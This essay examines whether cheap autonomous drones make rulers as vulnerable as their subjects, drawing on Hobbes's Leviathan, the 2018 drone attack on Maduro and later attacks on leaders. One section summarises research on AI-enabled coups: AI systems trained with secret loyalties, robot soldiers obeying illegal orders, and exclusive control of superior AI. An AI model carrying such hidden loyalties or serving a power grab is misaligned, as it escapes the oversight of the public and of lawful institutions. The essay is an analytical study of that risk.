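# Cheap autonomous drones and whether they make the powerful and the weak equally vulnerable

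## The claim that AI spreads the power to kill, and Hobbes on equality

For most of their history, armed drones were expensive and only a few states had them. Choussat (2026) estimates that by 2026 a small drone carrying explosives cost about $500. By then, drones of various kinds were causing most of the casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Software is also taking over more of the flying and, in some cases, the choice of whom to attack.

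Writers on AI disagree about how it affects political power. Many hold the *concentration thesis*, that AI gathers the power to kill in fewer hands because it replaces the people whose cooperation rulers need. Others hold the *distribution thesis*, that AI and cheap drones spread that power to more actors, including weaker ones, which makes the strong vulnerable to the weak.

The distribution thesis revives a premise of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes based the classic argument for having a state on the claim that people are near enough in power that even the weakest can kill the strongest. This *Hobbesian equality* looks dated beside tanks, bombers and bodyguards, but it may be true again if a drone costing a few hundred dollars can reach a president. If so, Hobbes's view that such equality leads to war matters a good deal.

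### Kinds of drone and degrees of autonomy

Three types of drone matter most for terrorism, according to *From the Editors*, a note from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. One is the Mavic, a four-rotor camera drone that the Chinese company DJI sells to the public. Soldiers use it to watch the enemy and sometimes to drop grenades. Another is the *FPV drone* (for "first-person view"), a small drone that a pilot steers using its camera, usually into the target. The largest is the *one-way attack drone*, such as the Iranian Shahed, which flies long distances and explodes on impact. Choussat puts the price of a Shahed in five figures. Armies also have *interceptor drones*, which are cheap drones that destroy other drones in flight.

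Most drones still need a human pilot and a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Severini (2026) notes in *War by Other Means* that Russia and Ukraine both fly some drones on a long optical fibre instead, which limits their range and movement. With *terminal guidance*, a human chooses the target and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, so losing the link at that stage no longer protects the target. A *fully autonomous drone* finds, selects and attacks targets without a human choosing them. Severini reports that both armies have used such drones and killed soldiers with them, though full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy.

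Autonomy matters to both theses because either a president or a militia could use autonomous drones without having to find, train or persuade pilots.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the concentration thesis in detail. Its argument begins with the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. According to the paper, people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Anyone planning a coup must first persuade some soldiers to join, which rarely works in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

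Machines that obey one person remove this check. They need not make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler would have little to fear from strikes or civil disobedience, because machines could do the strikers' work. In time, the ruler could discard even the people who helped with the coup.

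Forethought does not think that AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default. It expects there to be pressure to make them follow the law, but it can imagine that pressure failing. In one of its scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival hurries robot soldiers into service. The head of state, who is commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. Other routes don't require anyone to win an open argument about whom the AI should obey. An executive at an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than any other at designing weapons or breaking into computers.

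So the claim that machines cannot refuse is a claim about how people will build them. Forethought itself recommends training military AI to refuse unlawful orders. This would keep a check in place but move it from many thousands of soldiers to the far fewer people who write and test the machines' instructions.

The argument also depends on AI well beyond what existed when the paper came out in April 2025, including systems that surpass top human experts at strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought concedes that if everyone had access to the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". But it expects access to narrow as development costs rise and as governments and companies restrict their most dangerous systems. The distribution thesis in effect assumes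 that second-best systems will be good enough for killing people.

James Kingston (2025) reaches the concentration thesis through military history. European princes created tax systems, capital markets and bureaucracies to pay for ever better armies. From the French Revolution onwards, states also needed their citizens as conscripts and weapons makers, and Kingston traces mass politics to this need. Drones and automated factories would end that need. He foresees "disempowerment for the many, hyper-power for the few", because people who don't fight the wars or make the weapons can't mutiny or usefully go on strike.

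This account of the history is rather cursory. Mass armies served dictatorships as well as democracies, and Kingston himself lists fascism and communism among the ideologies that grew up with mass warfare. The state's need for its people therefore gave them some influence but did not reliably make them free. His forecast also holds if the technical capacity does not spread, a condition much like Forethought's. His proposed remedy for Britain is a population that knows how to build and control robots.

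Severini, a doctoral student in government at Georgetown University, puts the same worry in Hobbes's terms. A sovereign's power is the combined force of the citizens, who can withdraw it by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying, but robots do none of these things. His opening example is an assault near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian brigade overran Russian positions using armed ground vehicles and drones, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. However, soldiers were steering the machines from the rear, and they could still refuse to fight. Severini thinks that any power soldiers lose will go to the firms that make and maintain the machines rather than to rulers. He cites a negotiation during the 2026 war with Iran that doubled the cost of each drone, in which SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription for controlling unmanned weapons.

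### Weak groups with good-enough machines

Brian Fishman (2026) writes in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that "advanced violence is democratizing." He expects AI, along with better robots and sensors, to let ever smaller groups attack chosen targets from a distance. Fishman directed research at the Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorists, hate groups and cartels. He is now co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, and he discloses that this gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

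Cheap autonomous drones matter mainly because they can strike from a distance. Armies have long spent heavily on the ability to hit a particular target from far away. Terrorists could not afford it, so they relied on ambushes and on cultures that celebrate suicide attackers, who carry the weapon to the target themselves. A drone that steers itself would give terrorists some of the range and precision that armies have.

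Fishman says weapons that select their own targets have three practical drawbacks: they may hit the wrong thing, they waste money when a complicated system fails, and destroying the wrong target does political and moral damage. These drawbacks restrain states more than they restrain terrorists, who have often accepted imprecise weapons and soft targets. A group that cares little about whom it hits can therefore use weaker AI. It can run an open model, which anybody can download and alter, on a simple device where no company can monitor it. Such a model might tell vehicles apart by size, or people by skin tone, clothing or gender. Most armies would want better identification than that before firing, but Fishman thinks it is enough for terrorist groups of several ideologies.

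He grants that states have "innumerable advantages" in developing AI, and that such crude systems may not change much on the Ukrainian front, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures. He worries about their use among civilians. He expects such attacks within the next few years, but does not claim that any have been recorded.

This is a good argument that small groups will kill more people, but a weaker one that the strong will become vulnerable. Software that can pick out a man in a certain kind of clothing is enough to attack a market, but an assassin needs to find one well-guarded person at a known place and time. Weak groups can use cheap AI because they tolerate its errors, which here means killing people other than the ruler. If Fishman is right, the spread of this power may well first affect people who were already easy to kill.

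Other terrorism researchers are nearly as confident about what drones can do. David Hambling, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets*, argues that any actor can now acquire drones, strike precisely from a significant range and get past older defences. Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argue in the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* (2025) that advances in Ukraine keep lowering the barriers to entry for both states and non-state groups. If a technology gets cheaper for everyone, the weak gain in absolute terms, but whether they gain on the strong depends on who uses it better. Analysts in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) judged that the jihadi movement could no longer mount anything as sophisticated as the attacks of September 11, 2001, but that new technologies posed an equally dangerous terrorist threat.

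The idea is older than today's drones. In 2015 Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum published a book on what they called technologies of mass empowerment. In Lawfare's *The Future of Violence*, they asked whether these technologies might leave Hobbes's Leviathan "toothless in a sea of super-empowered smaller fishes". A Hoover Institution essay on insect-sized lethal robots concluded that they would leave people everywhere "simultaneously vulnerable and threatening to others". That phrase nearly defines *mutual vulnerability*, a condition in which each party can seriously harm the other and neither can prevent it.

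In an even older source, the October 1945 newspaper essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and muskets and hand grenades as democratic ones. His rule covers both theses, since an FPV drone resembles the musket and a vast coordinated swarm resembles the bomber fleet. But he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a qualification people tend to leave out when they cite the rule.

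The two theses are compatible, because a government might no longer need anyone's cooperation and still be unable to stop a stranger with a drone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds both in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI to keep making it easier for individuals and small groups to cause destruction, with biological weapons as his main case. He also argues that autocrats will no longer need human enforcers, and that a swarm of millions or billions of autonomous drones could be an "unbeatable army", able to defeat any military and follow every citizen around. He thinks the seizure of power by large actors probably deserves substantially more worry than destruction by small ones.

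### Hobbes's argument, from equality to the state

Hobbes starts chapter 13 of *Leviathan* from equality. He does not suppose that everyone is equally strong. He supposes that the differences are too small for anybody to rely on, because the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who are in the same danger. Secret plotting is the method of one weak person acting alone, and confederacy is the method of several acting together. He finds people even more equal in mind than in body, since practical wisdom comes from experience and time hands that out to everybody. (As further evidence he observes that all men seem content with their own share of wisdom.)

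Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house must then expect others to join forces to take it and perhaps kill him, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from others. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust *diffidence*, a word that now means shyness. This distrust leads people to attack first for safety. Waiting is unsafe when anyone can kill you, so the reasonable course is to subdue everyone you can until you see no power left that could endanger you. A few people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, which forces even those who would have been content with what they had to expand.

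The outcome is war of every man against every man. For Hobbes, war lasts as long as people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, so it need not involve continual fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days and not just a shower or two. War is possible because of *anarchy*, the absence of a power able to enforce peace among the parties, whether or not they are fighting. Nobody farms, builds or trades in such a condition, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds.

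Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people to peace. They can work out by reason that each should give up his right to everything, provided the others do so too. But nobody can trust the others to do it. Hobbes gives the reason in chapter 17: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He then rejects some easier solutions. A small alliance gives no security, because a few extra men on the other side can tip the balance and invite an attack. A large crowd with no single direction quarrels. An alliance formed for one war dissolves when the war ends.

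The remaining option is a covenant of every man with every man. Each authorises one man, or one assembly, to act for him, on condition that the rest do the same. That man or assembly becomes the sovereign, with so much combined force that fear of it keeps everyone at peace. In chapter 18 Hobbes adds that the sovereign makes no promise in this covenant and so cannot break it, and that subjects can never justly punish him.

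Hobbes says in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. Foreign war or discord at home can destroy a commonwealth. A monarch's death can too, but only if he leaves no known kin and has named no heir. On this account, assassinating a ruler by drone does not by itself return his subjects to the state of nature if a successor is ready.

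Hobbes therefore sees equality as the cause of war and a reason for having a state, never as a source of peace. Peace comes from an inequality that people create on purpose, between the sovereign and everybody else. Hobbes's argument doesn't support the hope that drones will make the powerful behave better by exposing them to the weak, though that hope may turn out to be right. On his argument, people need a sovereign more when a weapon lets any subject kill any other. If a weapon lets any subject defeat the sovereign, the sovereign can no longer provide the protection for which people obeyed. Hobbes comes closest to the hopeful view when he says that fear of death inclines people to peace, but by peace he means submission to a common power. Economists have since used formal models of anarchy to study whether roughly equal parties might reach some order without such a power.

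Chapter 21 also bears on the concentration thesis, because Hobbes was surprisingly lenient towards soldiers. A man whom the sovereign orders to fight may in many cases refuse without injustice, for instance if he sends a capable substitute, and running away from battle out of fear is dishonourable but not unjust. The excuse no longer applies when the defence of the commonwealth needs everyone who can bear arms. *Deadly Force*, an essay on Hobbes and drone warfare, explains that the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou sees a tension here, because the state promises to protect its subjects and then, in wartime, orders them to risk death. Drones appear to resolve this tension by letting the state fight without breaking its promise. Chamayou describes the same development that alarms Kingston and Severini. If a state never has to ask its people to die for it, it protects them better but also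 has one less reason to take their views into account.

### Three equalities

Writers in this debate often say that drones "level the field" without saying between whom. At least three relations are relevant, and a weapon can make one more equal while making another less equal.

The equality Hobbes describes in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* is between subjects, such as neighbours, rival gangs or hostile communities, who can all kill one another. Cheap drones could plausibly increase this equality. If Hobbes is right, people would respond by wanting a stronger government.

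Hobbes's covenant in chapter 17 is meant to abolish equality between subject and ruler, and the two theses disagree most directly about this equality. Forethought expects rulers to become even more powerful relative to their subjects, while the ambitious form of the distribution thesis is that subjects will become as powerful as their rulers. The hardest cases to place are *non-state armed groups*, which are organised armed bodies outside government, such as rebel armies, militias and cartels, because they are weaker than the army they fight but much stronger than the villagers they threaten.

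Equality between states is a separate matter. Hobbes describes kings as standing like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, and with forts and guns along their frontiers. He finds this posture of war tolerable because kings still keep up their subjects' industry, so it does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

Much of the most striking evidence that AI spreads the power to kill concerns weaker states fighting stronger ones. Choussat writes that cheap drones have let Ukrainians and Iranians blunt the conventional forces of far stronger powers. The weaker parties here are governments, with treasuries, factories, intelligence services and conscripts. Their success shows that a smaller state can hurt a larger one, but it shows little about whether a citizen can hurt a state. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*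 nevertheless uses Israeli and Ukrainian drone operations to suggest what rebels and ordinary people might do.

Orwell considered equality between states separately from the state's power over the individual. He thought a cheap atomic bomb would have wiped out the distinction between great and small states and also weakened the state's power over the individual. Since the bomb was expensive, he expected it to put the few states that had it on an equal footing, widen the gap between them and everyone else, and leave oppressed classes and peoples with no power to revolt.

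### Five steps in the distribution thesis

In its ambitious form, the thesis that cheap drones make the powerful and the weak equally vulnerable is a chain of five claims:

1. The weapon is within the weak party's means.
2. It reaches the strong.
3. The strong cannot cheaply protect themselves.
4. Rulers are exposed as well as their subjects.
5. This exposure makes rulers show restraint or bargain.

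Besides the purchase price of a drone, the means for an attack include explosives, parts, someone who can fly or program the machine, and enough secrecy to practise. Reach depends on both range and information, since an attacker has to know where the target will be. For example, the assailants who sent explosive drones towards President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in 2018 chose a public parade for their attack.

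The usual measure of the third claim is the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. For example, a defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $50,000 drone faces a ratio of 20. Interceptor drones could lower the ratio considerably, and they are the kind of answer that Orwell's qualification allows for. Even at a high ratio, the strong may still be able to defend themselves, because they are usually richer. A ruler who has to protect one person and a few buildings can afford a ratio that would ruin a country trying to protect every power station.

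That difference is why the exposure of rulers has to be considered separately. Drones might kill soldiers, wreck refineries and terrorise towns while the people who give the orders stay safe in bunkers. The power to kill would then have spread without making subject and ruler equal in Hobbes's sense. If drones can reach rulers, the two sides are mutually vulnerable, because rulers could always harm their subjects.

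The last claim is about politics and does not follow from the others. Evidence for it would be a concession, a ceasefire or an abandoned operation traceable to a ruler's fear for his own safety. But frightened rulers can instead stay indoors, watch their subjects more closely, or kill their likely attackers first, as one would expect from Hobbes's account of diffidence. Orwell likewise thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, or might have plunged everyone back into barbarism.

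## The 2018 drone attack on Nicolás Maduro

On 4 August 2018, President Nicolás Maduro was speaking outdoors on Avenida Bolívar, one of the main streets of Caracas, to mark the 81st anniversary of Venezuela's National Guard. State television was showing the speech live. At 5:41 pm something exploded in the air. Maduro's wife, Cilia Flores, winced and looked up, and bodyguards rushed to cover the president with black shields. Seconds later there was a second explosion. Hundreds of guardsmen broke formation and ran, and the broadcast cut out.

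The explosions came from two commercial drones. One blew up over or near the guardsmen, and the other hit an apartment building two blocks away and started a fire. Nobody died. Eight or nine people were injured, depending on the source. Nearly all were soldiers, and one was a girl in the apartment building. Maduro was unhurt and later said he had first thought the noise was fireworks. CNN (2019) called the attack the first known attempt to kill a head of state with a retail drone. In the nearest precedent, a drone harmlessly disrupted a public appearance by the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, in 2013, apparently as a rival party's publicity stunt.

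Venezuelans disagreed from the first hour about whether the 2018 drone attack on Nicolás Maduro was an assassination attempt. If it was, it looks like an ideal case for the distribution thesis, since a few people with shop-bought drones got close to a president.

### What happened, and who did it

The next day, interior minister Néstor Reverol said that assailants had flown two drones at Maduro and other leaders. According to his account in MPR News' *Venezuela detains 6 in failed drone attack aimed at Maduro* (2018), the military knocked one off course electronically and the other crashed into the building. The communications minister, Jorge Rodríguez, said there were three drones and insisted that the troops had held their ranks, although the broadcast showed them breaking ranks.

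Three fire officials at the scene said anonymously that a gas tank had exploded inside an apartment, according to MPR News' *Venezuelan government claims drone strikes targeted Maduro* (2018). But Caracas Chronicles' *A Couple of Drones* (2018) recounts that residents of the building rejected this explanation and described a drone. Local reporters also found that the apartments had piped gas.

The best independent evidence comes from Bellingcat, an investigative website that works from public videos and photographs. Bellingcat lined up two recordings of the speech and heard two explosions. It also worked out where two other videos were filmed, one showing a drone exploding and the other a drone falling beside a building. DroneDJ's *Analysis supports claim drones were used in assassination attempt of President Maduro* reports Bellingcat's conclusions that both drones probably carried explosives,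 and that the second came down about 400 metres from the stage, 14 seconds after the first explosion, and probably caused the fire. Bellingcat could not tell who had sent the drones.

These findings also count against a theory from Rocío San Miguel, who heads the Venezuelan monitoring group Control Ciudadano. She held that the military had lost control of one of its own drones and shot it down, and that the fire in the building was a coincidence. But a video shows a second drone falling next to the apartment that burned.

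Many people suspected that the government had staged the whole thing. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, suggested the next morning that it might be a pretext. Julio Borges, an opposition leader in Bogotá, called it a farce to justify persecution. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Maduro's government routinely accused its opponents of plots. Within hours he had blamed this one on the far right, conspirators in Miami and Bogotá, and the Colombian president, Juan Manuel Santos. (The Colombian government replied that Santos had been busy with his granddaughter's baptism.)

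Governments also benefit from real attacks, so Maduro's gains are weak evidence that he staged this one. David Smilde of the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA) thought the attack was too amateurish to look like something the government had arranged for political gain. A government staging an attack would probably also have kept soldiers fleeing in panic off live television. The investment firm Torino Capital observed, as MPR News reported, that their flight "strongly contrasts with the idea of monolithic control and loyalty" that Maduro prided himself on.

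Several people claimed responsibility, but none very convincingly. A little-known group called Soldiers in T-shirts said soldiers had shot down its two drones. Salvatore Lucchese, a former police chief, told Reuters he had helped organise the attack, then wrote on Twitter that he had done nothing.

Two anonymous men gave more useful accounts. One, a military dissident, told Bloomberg in a report carried by the Star Tribune that a mostly civilian group had approached his own group in Bogotá in April 2018. They proposed killing Maduro together and showed his group videos of armed drones on a Colombian farm. His group declined because it found the other group unprofessional and wanted to put Maduro on trial, not kill him.

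The other man told CNN in 2019 that he was one of the organisers. He supplied videos of the drones and of practice flights in rural Colombia, in which the men complain that the screws are too small and that they can't read the Chinese on the boxes. He described the group as army defectors and others, while the dissident remembered mostly civilians. Both descriptions could fit a mixed group.

CNN also reported that US officials briefed on the intelligence had come to believe it was a genuine attack that went wrong. Their view carries some weight because it was politically awkward for them. It contradicted Juan Guaidó, whom Washington recognised as Venezuela's interim president and who told CNN in the same report that he suspected Maduro's government was behind the incident.

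Two drones almost certainly exploded near the parade, and they very likely carried bombs meant to kill Maduro. It is much less clear who was behind the attack. The government may have known of a real plot in advance. In December 2017, Óscar Pérez, a rebel police officer, had alleged that two of the men the government later accused were selling it information.

It is also unclear why the attack failed. The government credited its jamming, and the organiser who spoke to CNN blamed the signal blockers that protect the president, which he said had suddenly come back on. Their agreement is some evidence for this explanation, but both sides had reason to favour it, because it makes the guards look competent and excuses the attackers. Mario Carratu, a former Venezuelan vice admiral, thought it more likely that the attackers had prepared badly.

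### Arrests, trials and releases

The government announced six arrests the day after the attack. By 22 August, the prosecutor general, Tarek William Saab, had counted 43 suspects and charged 25 of them. Around the time of the attack, security forces also detained eleven journalists, whom they later released. The detentions made it harder to check the official account.

On 7 August, in a television broadcast, Maduro accused Borges and another opposition deputy, Juan Requesens. That evening agents of SEBIN, the intelligence service, seized Requesens and his sister. They soon released her but kept him. Under Venezuela's constitution, only the Supreme Court can order a deputy's arrest, and only with the National Assembly's authorisation, which it had not given. On 8 August, when Requesens was already in custody, a rival assembly loyal to Maduro stripped both deputies of their immunity. The Supreme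 Court then ordered Borges's arrest, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Weekly Roundup 8/13/18* (2018).

Requesens's family heard nothing from him for five days. Caracas Chronicles' *Maduro’s Regime Commits Crimes Against Humanity. What Now?* (2020) reports that UN investigators later held SEBIN responsible for his enforced disappearance.

On 10 August Rodríguez broadcast a video in which Requesens said that Borges had asked him to help a man get from Venezuela to Colombia. The man was one of the accused, but Requesens gave no details of any attack. In a second video he stood in soiled underwear. His party said that his captors had drugged and tortured him and had threatened to kill his parents. An opposition deputy and doctor saw signs of drugging, but he had only the footage to go on and was a political ally of Requesens. Requesens told his lawyer that he could not remember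 recording the confession. The prosecution never submitted any of the videos as evidence, which gives some reason to doubt that officials believed them.

The authorities moved the former MP to house arrest in August 2020, according to Briefly's *Up to 30 years in jail for ex-MP, 16 others*, though accounts of the case often say he was freed then. Two years later, a court sentenced him to eight years in prison. Sequera (2022) reports that he was one of 17 people sentenced over the attack, and that his family and Guaidó denied he was involved. He left house arrest in October 2023, along with four other detainees.

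The authorities arrested Fernando Albán, another opposition politician, in October 2018 on suspicion of involvement in the attack, and he died in SEBIN's headquarters three days later. Officials called his death a suicide, but his family and party called it murder.

The government also prosecuted soldiers. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council (2020) counted six serving or former officers among the accused, all before civilian courts. The mission heard that the government preferred these courts partly because it considered the judges loyal. In every officer's case that the mission examined, across several alleged plots, judicial authorities refused to investigate claims of torture, even when defendants came to court with visible marks. Convictions from these courts therefore provide almost no evidence of who sent the drones.

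Some of the longest sentences went to people whose connection with the attack was slight or disputed. Emirlendris Benítez, who sold clothes, shoes and cosmetics in Barquisimeto, was sentenced to 30 years. The day after the attack, when she was four months pregnant, police stopped a car in which she was travelling with her partner and two other people. Her lawyers said there was no direct evidence against her beyond her presence in the car, according to Infobae's *Quién es Emirlendris Benítez, la ex presa política venezolana* (2026).

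In December 2022 a court sentenced three more people to 30 years in prison. Two of them were the sister of an alleged financier and her husband, a retired major. A UN working group had already called the couple's arrests arbitrary (The Malaysian Insight, *3 get 30 years’ jail for drone attack on Venezuelan leader*, 2022).

Benítez left prison in a wheelchair in August 2026. Ávila (2026) reports in *Torture, broken families and years behind bars* that her jailers had tortured her while she was pregnant and that she had lost the baby. By the time of her release, the United States had captured Maduro, and his successors were negotiating with the opposition.

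### The attack and the five steps

The first of the five steps in the distribution thesis concerns whether the weak can afford the weapon. The drones were the easiest part to get, since the attackers could order them online. If the CNN account is right, they also needed explosives, a rented farm in another country, and a way to smuggle everything over the border.

The plotters also needed partners, and they gave up secrecy by looking for them. Bloomberg's dissident knew four months beforehand of a plot to kill Maduro with drones, because the plotters had tried to recruit his group. A Peruvian-American talk-show host said he had also known in advance. Hobbes says the weak can kill the strong by secret machination or by confederacy, but in practice each makes the other harder. A cheap weapon helps most when people can use it without confederates, and the plotters apparently still needed them.

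The drones reached the parade, but neither exploded close enough to kill Maduro. They got that near partly because he was standing at a public ceremony at an announced time. Getting near a ruler at other times is difficult without inside help, and drones do little to change that.

Maduro's guards had shields and used jamming, which may or may not have worked. Nobody has established what stopped the drones, so no useful cost-exchange ratio can be calculated. In *Attack of the Assassin Drones*, Bergen and Salyk-Virk (2018) expected that a workable drone assassination would change how governments protect leaders at public events. Within two days, Colombia banned drones around the inauguration of its new president, Iván Duque. A ban does not stop someone willing to commit murder, but it lets guards treat any drone they see as hostile. Leaders can also speak indoors, which costs little money but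 may politically hurt a ruler who wants crowds to see him.

The attack injured guardsmen and a girl in her home but not Maduro, which suggests that the ruler was less exposed than his subjects. He had a serious scare, and the broadcast made him look vulnerable, but analysts thought he still had the military's support. His defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, claimed that the attackers wanted to kill the whole top leadership. If so, they may have understood, as Hobbes did, that a state can survive a ruler's death when a successor is ready. But killing several leaders at once is much harder than killing one.

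The case contradicts the thesis most clearly at the final step, from exposure to restraint. Maduro made no concession that anyone has traced to the drones. He arrested people, including some of his main political opponents, much as Hobbes's account of diffidence would predict. It is hard to say how much of this repression the attack caused, because the government was already jailing opponents. The UN mission describes the imprisonment of the opposition leader Leopoldo López in 2014 and a campaign of house raids in 2017. The attack may have given Maduro an occasion for repression he already wanted to carry out.

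The prisoner releases came years later and under a different kind of pressure, applied each time by a much stronger state. When Requesens left house arrest in 2023, Washington had given Maduro until the end of November to start freeing political prisoners, as WKZO reported. The releases of 2026 followed Maduro's capture by a foreign army.

Drones protected some of the attackers by letting them operate from a distance. The organiser CNN interviewed was still free seven months later, whereas Pérez, who had flown a stolen helicopter over Caracas in 2017 and dropped grenades on government buildings, died in a gun battle with security forces. But a ruler who cannot catch the pilot can still punish whoever is within reach, as happened to Benítez.

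People piloted both drones, so the attack provides evidence about cheap drones but very little about AI. It also illustrates why rulers worry about depending on soldiers, a dependence that machines would end according to the concentration thesis. By the organiser's account, some of the attackers had served in Maduro's army, and his guardsmen ran when the bombs went off.

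## Attacks and plots against leaders since 2018

Attackers have used drones against national leaders several times since the failed attempt in Caracas. The table lists the five best-known cases. None killed a head of state or government, although the first killed an intelligence chief.

| Date and place | Target | Attacker | State behind it? | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019, al-Anad air base, Yemen | Government commanders at a parade | The Houthis, who claimed it | Iran armed the Houthis, but nobody has shown that it ordered the attack | At least six dead, including an intelligence chief | The Saudi-led coalition bombed Houthi drone sites |
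| November 2021, Baghdad | Prime minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi, at home | Unclaimed; suspicion fell on militias close to Iran | Iran backed the suspects but condemned the attack | Several guards hurt; Kadhimi survived | He called for calm |
| May 2023, Moscow | The Kremlin; President Vladimir Putin was elsewhere | Disputed; probably a Ukrainian unit | Probably Ukraine, which denied it | Slight damage | Russia called it an assassination attempt and threatened to retaliate |
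| July 2024, Gebeit, Sudan | General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, at a graduation ceremony | The army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, who denied it | Many accuse the United Arab Emirates of arming the force, which it denies | Five dead; Burhan unhurt | He said the army would not negotiate |
| October 2024, Caesarea, Israel | The house of prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who was away | Hezbollah, which claimed it | Iran armed and funded Hezbollah | Slight damage | He vowed to continue the war |

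Most of these attackers were weaker than the governments they were fighting but much stronger than a lone citizen. The Houthis ruled Yemen's capital and much of its population. The Rapid Support Forces began as an arm of the Sudanese state and had tens of thousands of fighters. Many of the Iraqi militias under suspicion drew government salaries. None of the attackers in the table resembles the small group of plotters in Caracas. The attacks therefore show that a well-supplied armed group can get a drone close to a leader, but they don't show that a lone citizen can.

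Most of those killed were people near the leader, as one would expect if rulers are less exposed than those around them. Two of the attacks struck military ceremonies and the other three struck buildings. A building is easy to find, but the leader may not be in it. The Caesarea drone hurt nobody, according to CBS News' *Drone strike launched at Netanyahu's home, no injuries reported*.

The Kremlin attack is the least certain entry. Some Western analysts suspected that Russia had staged it. Three weeks after the attack, the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies thought, with low confidence, that a Ukrainian special military or intelligence unit was probably responsible. The two small drones exploded over a roof at night while Putin was elsewhere, so they were unlikely to kill him, and the aim may have been to embarrass him.

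The list is certainly incomplete, because it leaves out mayors, rebel commanders and officers near a front line, and can include only attacks that became public. Bodyguards may never mention the plots they stop, and police announce plots before any court has tested the evidence. In October 2025, Belgian police arrested three young people in Antwerp on suspicion of planning a jihadist attack on politicians, including Prime Minister Bart De Wever. Prosecutors said the suspects apparently meant to build a drone that could carry a bomb, but police caught them before they flew anything. This is the closest parallel to the Caracas plot since then, because it involved a few people with no known state behind them.

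Governments also have reasons to invent attacks. In December 2025, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that 91 Ukrainian drones had attacked one of Putin's residences, and that Russia would therefore revise its position in peace talks. Ukraine called this a fabrication. American newspapers reported that the CIA had concluded that Ukraine was not targeting the residence. If that is right, Russia used a false claim of an attack on its leader to seek a diplomatic advantage.

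Some incidents are too unclear to count as attacks. In March 2026, US officials detected unidentified drones above the Washington army base where Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth live. They could not tell where the drones had come from, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drones over base where Rubio, Hegseth live raise security concerns* (2026).

### The reported Iranian plot against Donald Trump

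On 14 November 2026, in the ninth month of the US-Israeli war with Iran, the newspaper Israel Hayom reported that Iran was planning to kill President Donald Trump and senior members of his administration. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had reportedly told the CIA that the attackers might use drones carrying explosives. The Yeshiva World's *Mossad Warns CIA of Iranian Assassination Plots Against Trump* (2026) adds that US agencies had asked Israel to help verify information about possible assassinations, and that the Mossad judged the information credible.

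The newspaper relied on unnamed Israeli and American officials, who said a second Western service had corroborated the intelligence. None of the accounts gave a date, place or operational details, as EconoTimes' *Mullin Says Daily Presidential Briefings Cover Iran-Related Threats* (2026) points out.

American officials confirmed much less in public. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on 15 November that presidential briefings covered Iranian threats every day, and that Trump and his family were "target number one". But he called the threats "aspirational" and did not confirm a drone plot. Deccan Chronicle's *Scott Bessent Confirms Military Base Relocation Amid Iranian Threats* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary had already confirmed moving to a military base because of Iranian threats, though he did not say they involved drones.

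A White House spokesperson said on 16 November that there were "no credible threats to the homeland" (Backus, 2026, *White House says "no credible threat" after Iran dirty bomb report*). She was responding to a separate CNN report, which said that Iran was developing plans to attack Washington with a chemical weapon or a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material. Taken literally, her statement also covers the drone plot. It is hard to reconcile with Trump's comment that the authorities were taking the dirty-bomb threat "very seriously" (Naharnet, 2026, *Iran dismisses 'fabricated' report on alleged plans to attack Washington*).

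Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that the country does not assassinate foreign officials and called the accusations Israeli psychological warfare, according to Vesti.az's *Иран отверг обвинения в подготовке убийств американских чиновников* (2026).

Israel Hayom linked the warning to the relocation of Rubio, Hegseth and Bessent, extra counter-drone systems at Trump's events, and fewer outdoor appearances by Trump and his officials. But Rubio and Hegseth were living on the Washington base by March, so a new warning in the autumn cannot explain their moves. The warning better explains Bessent's move, and he has confirmed the reason for it.

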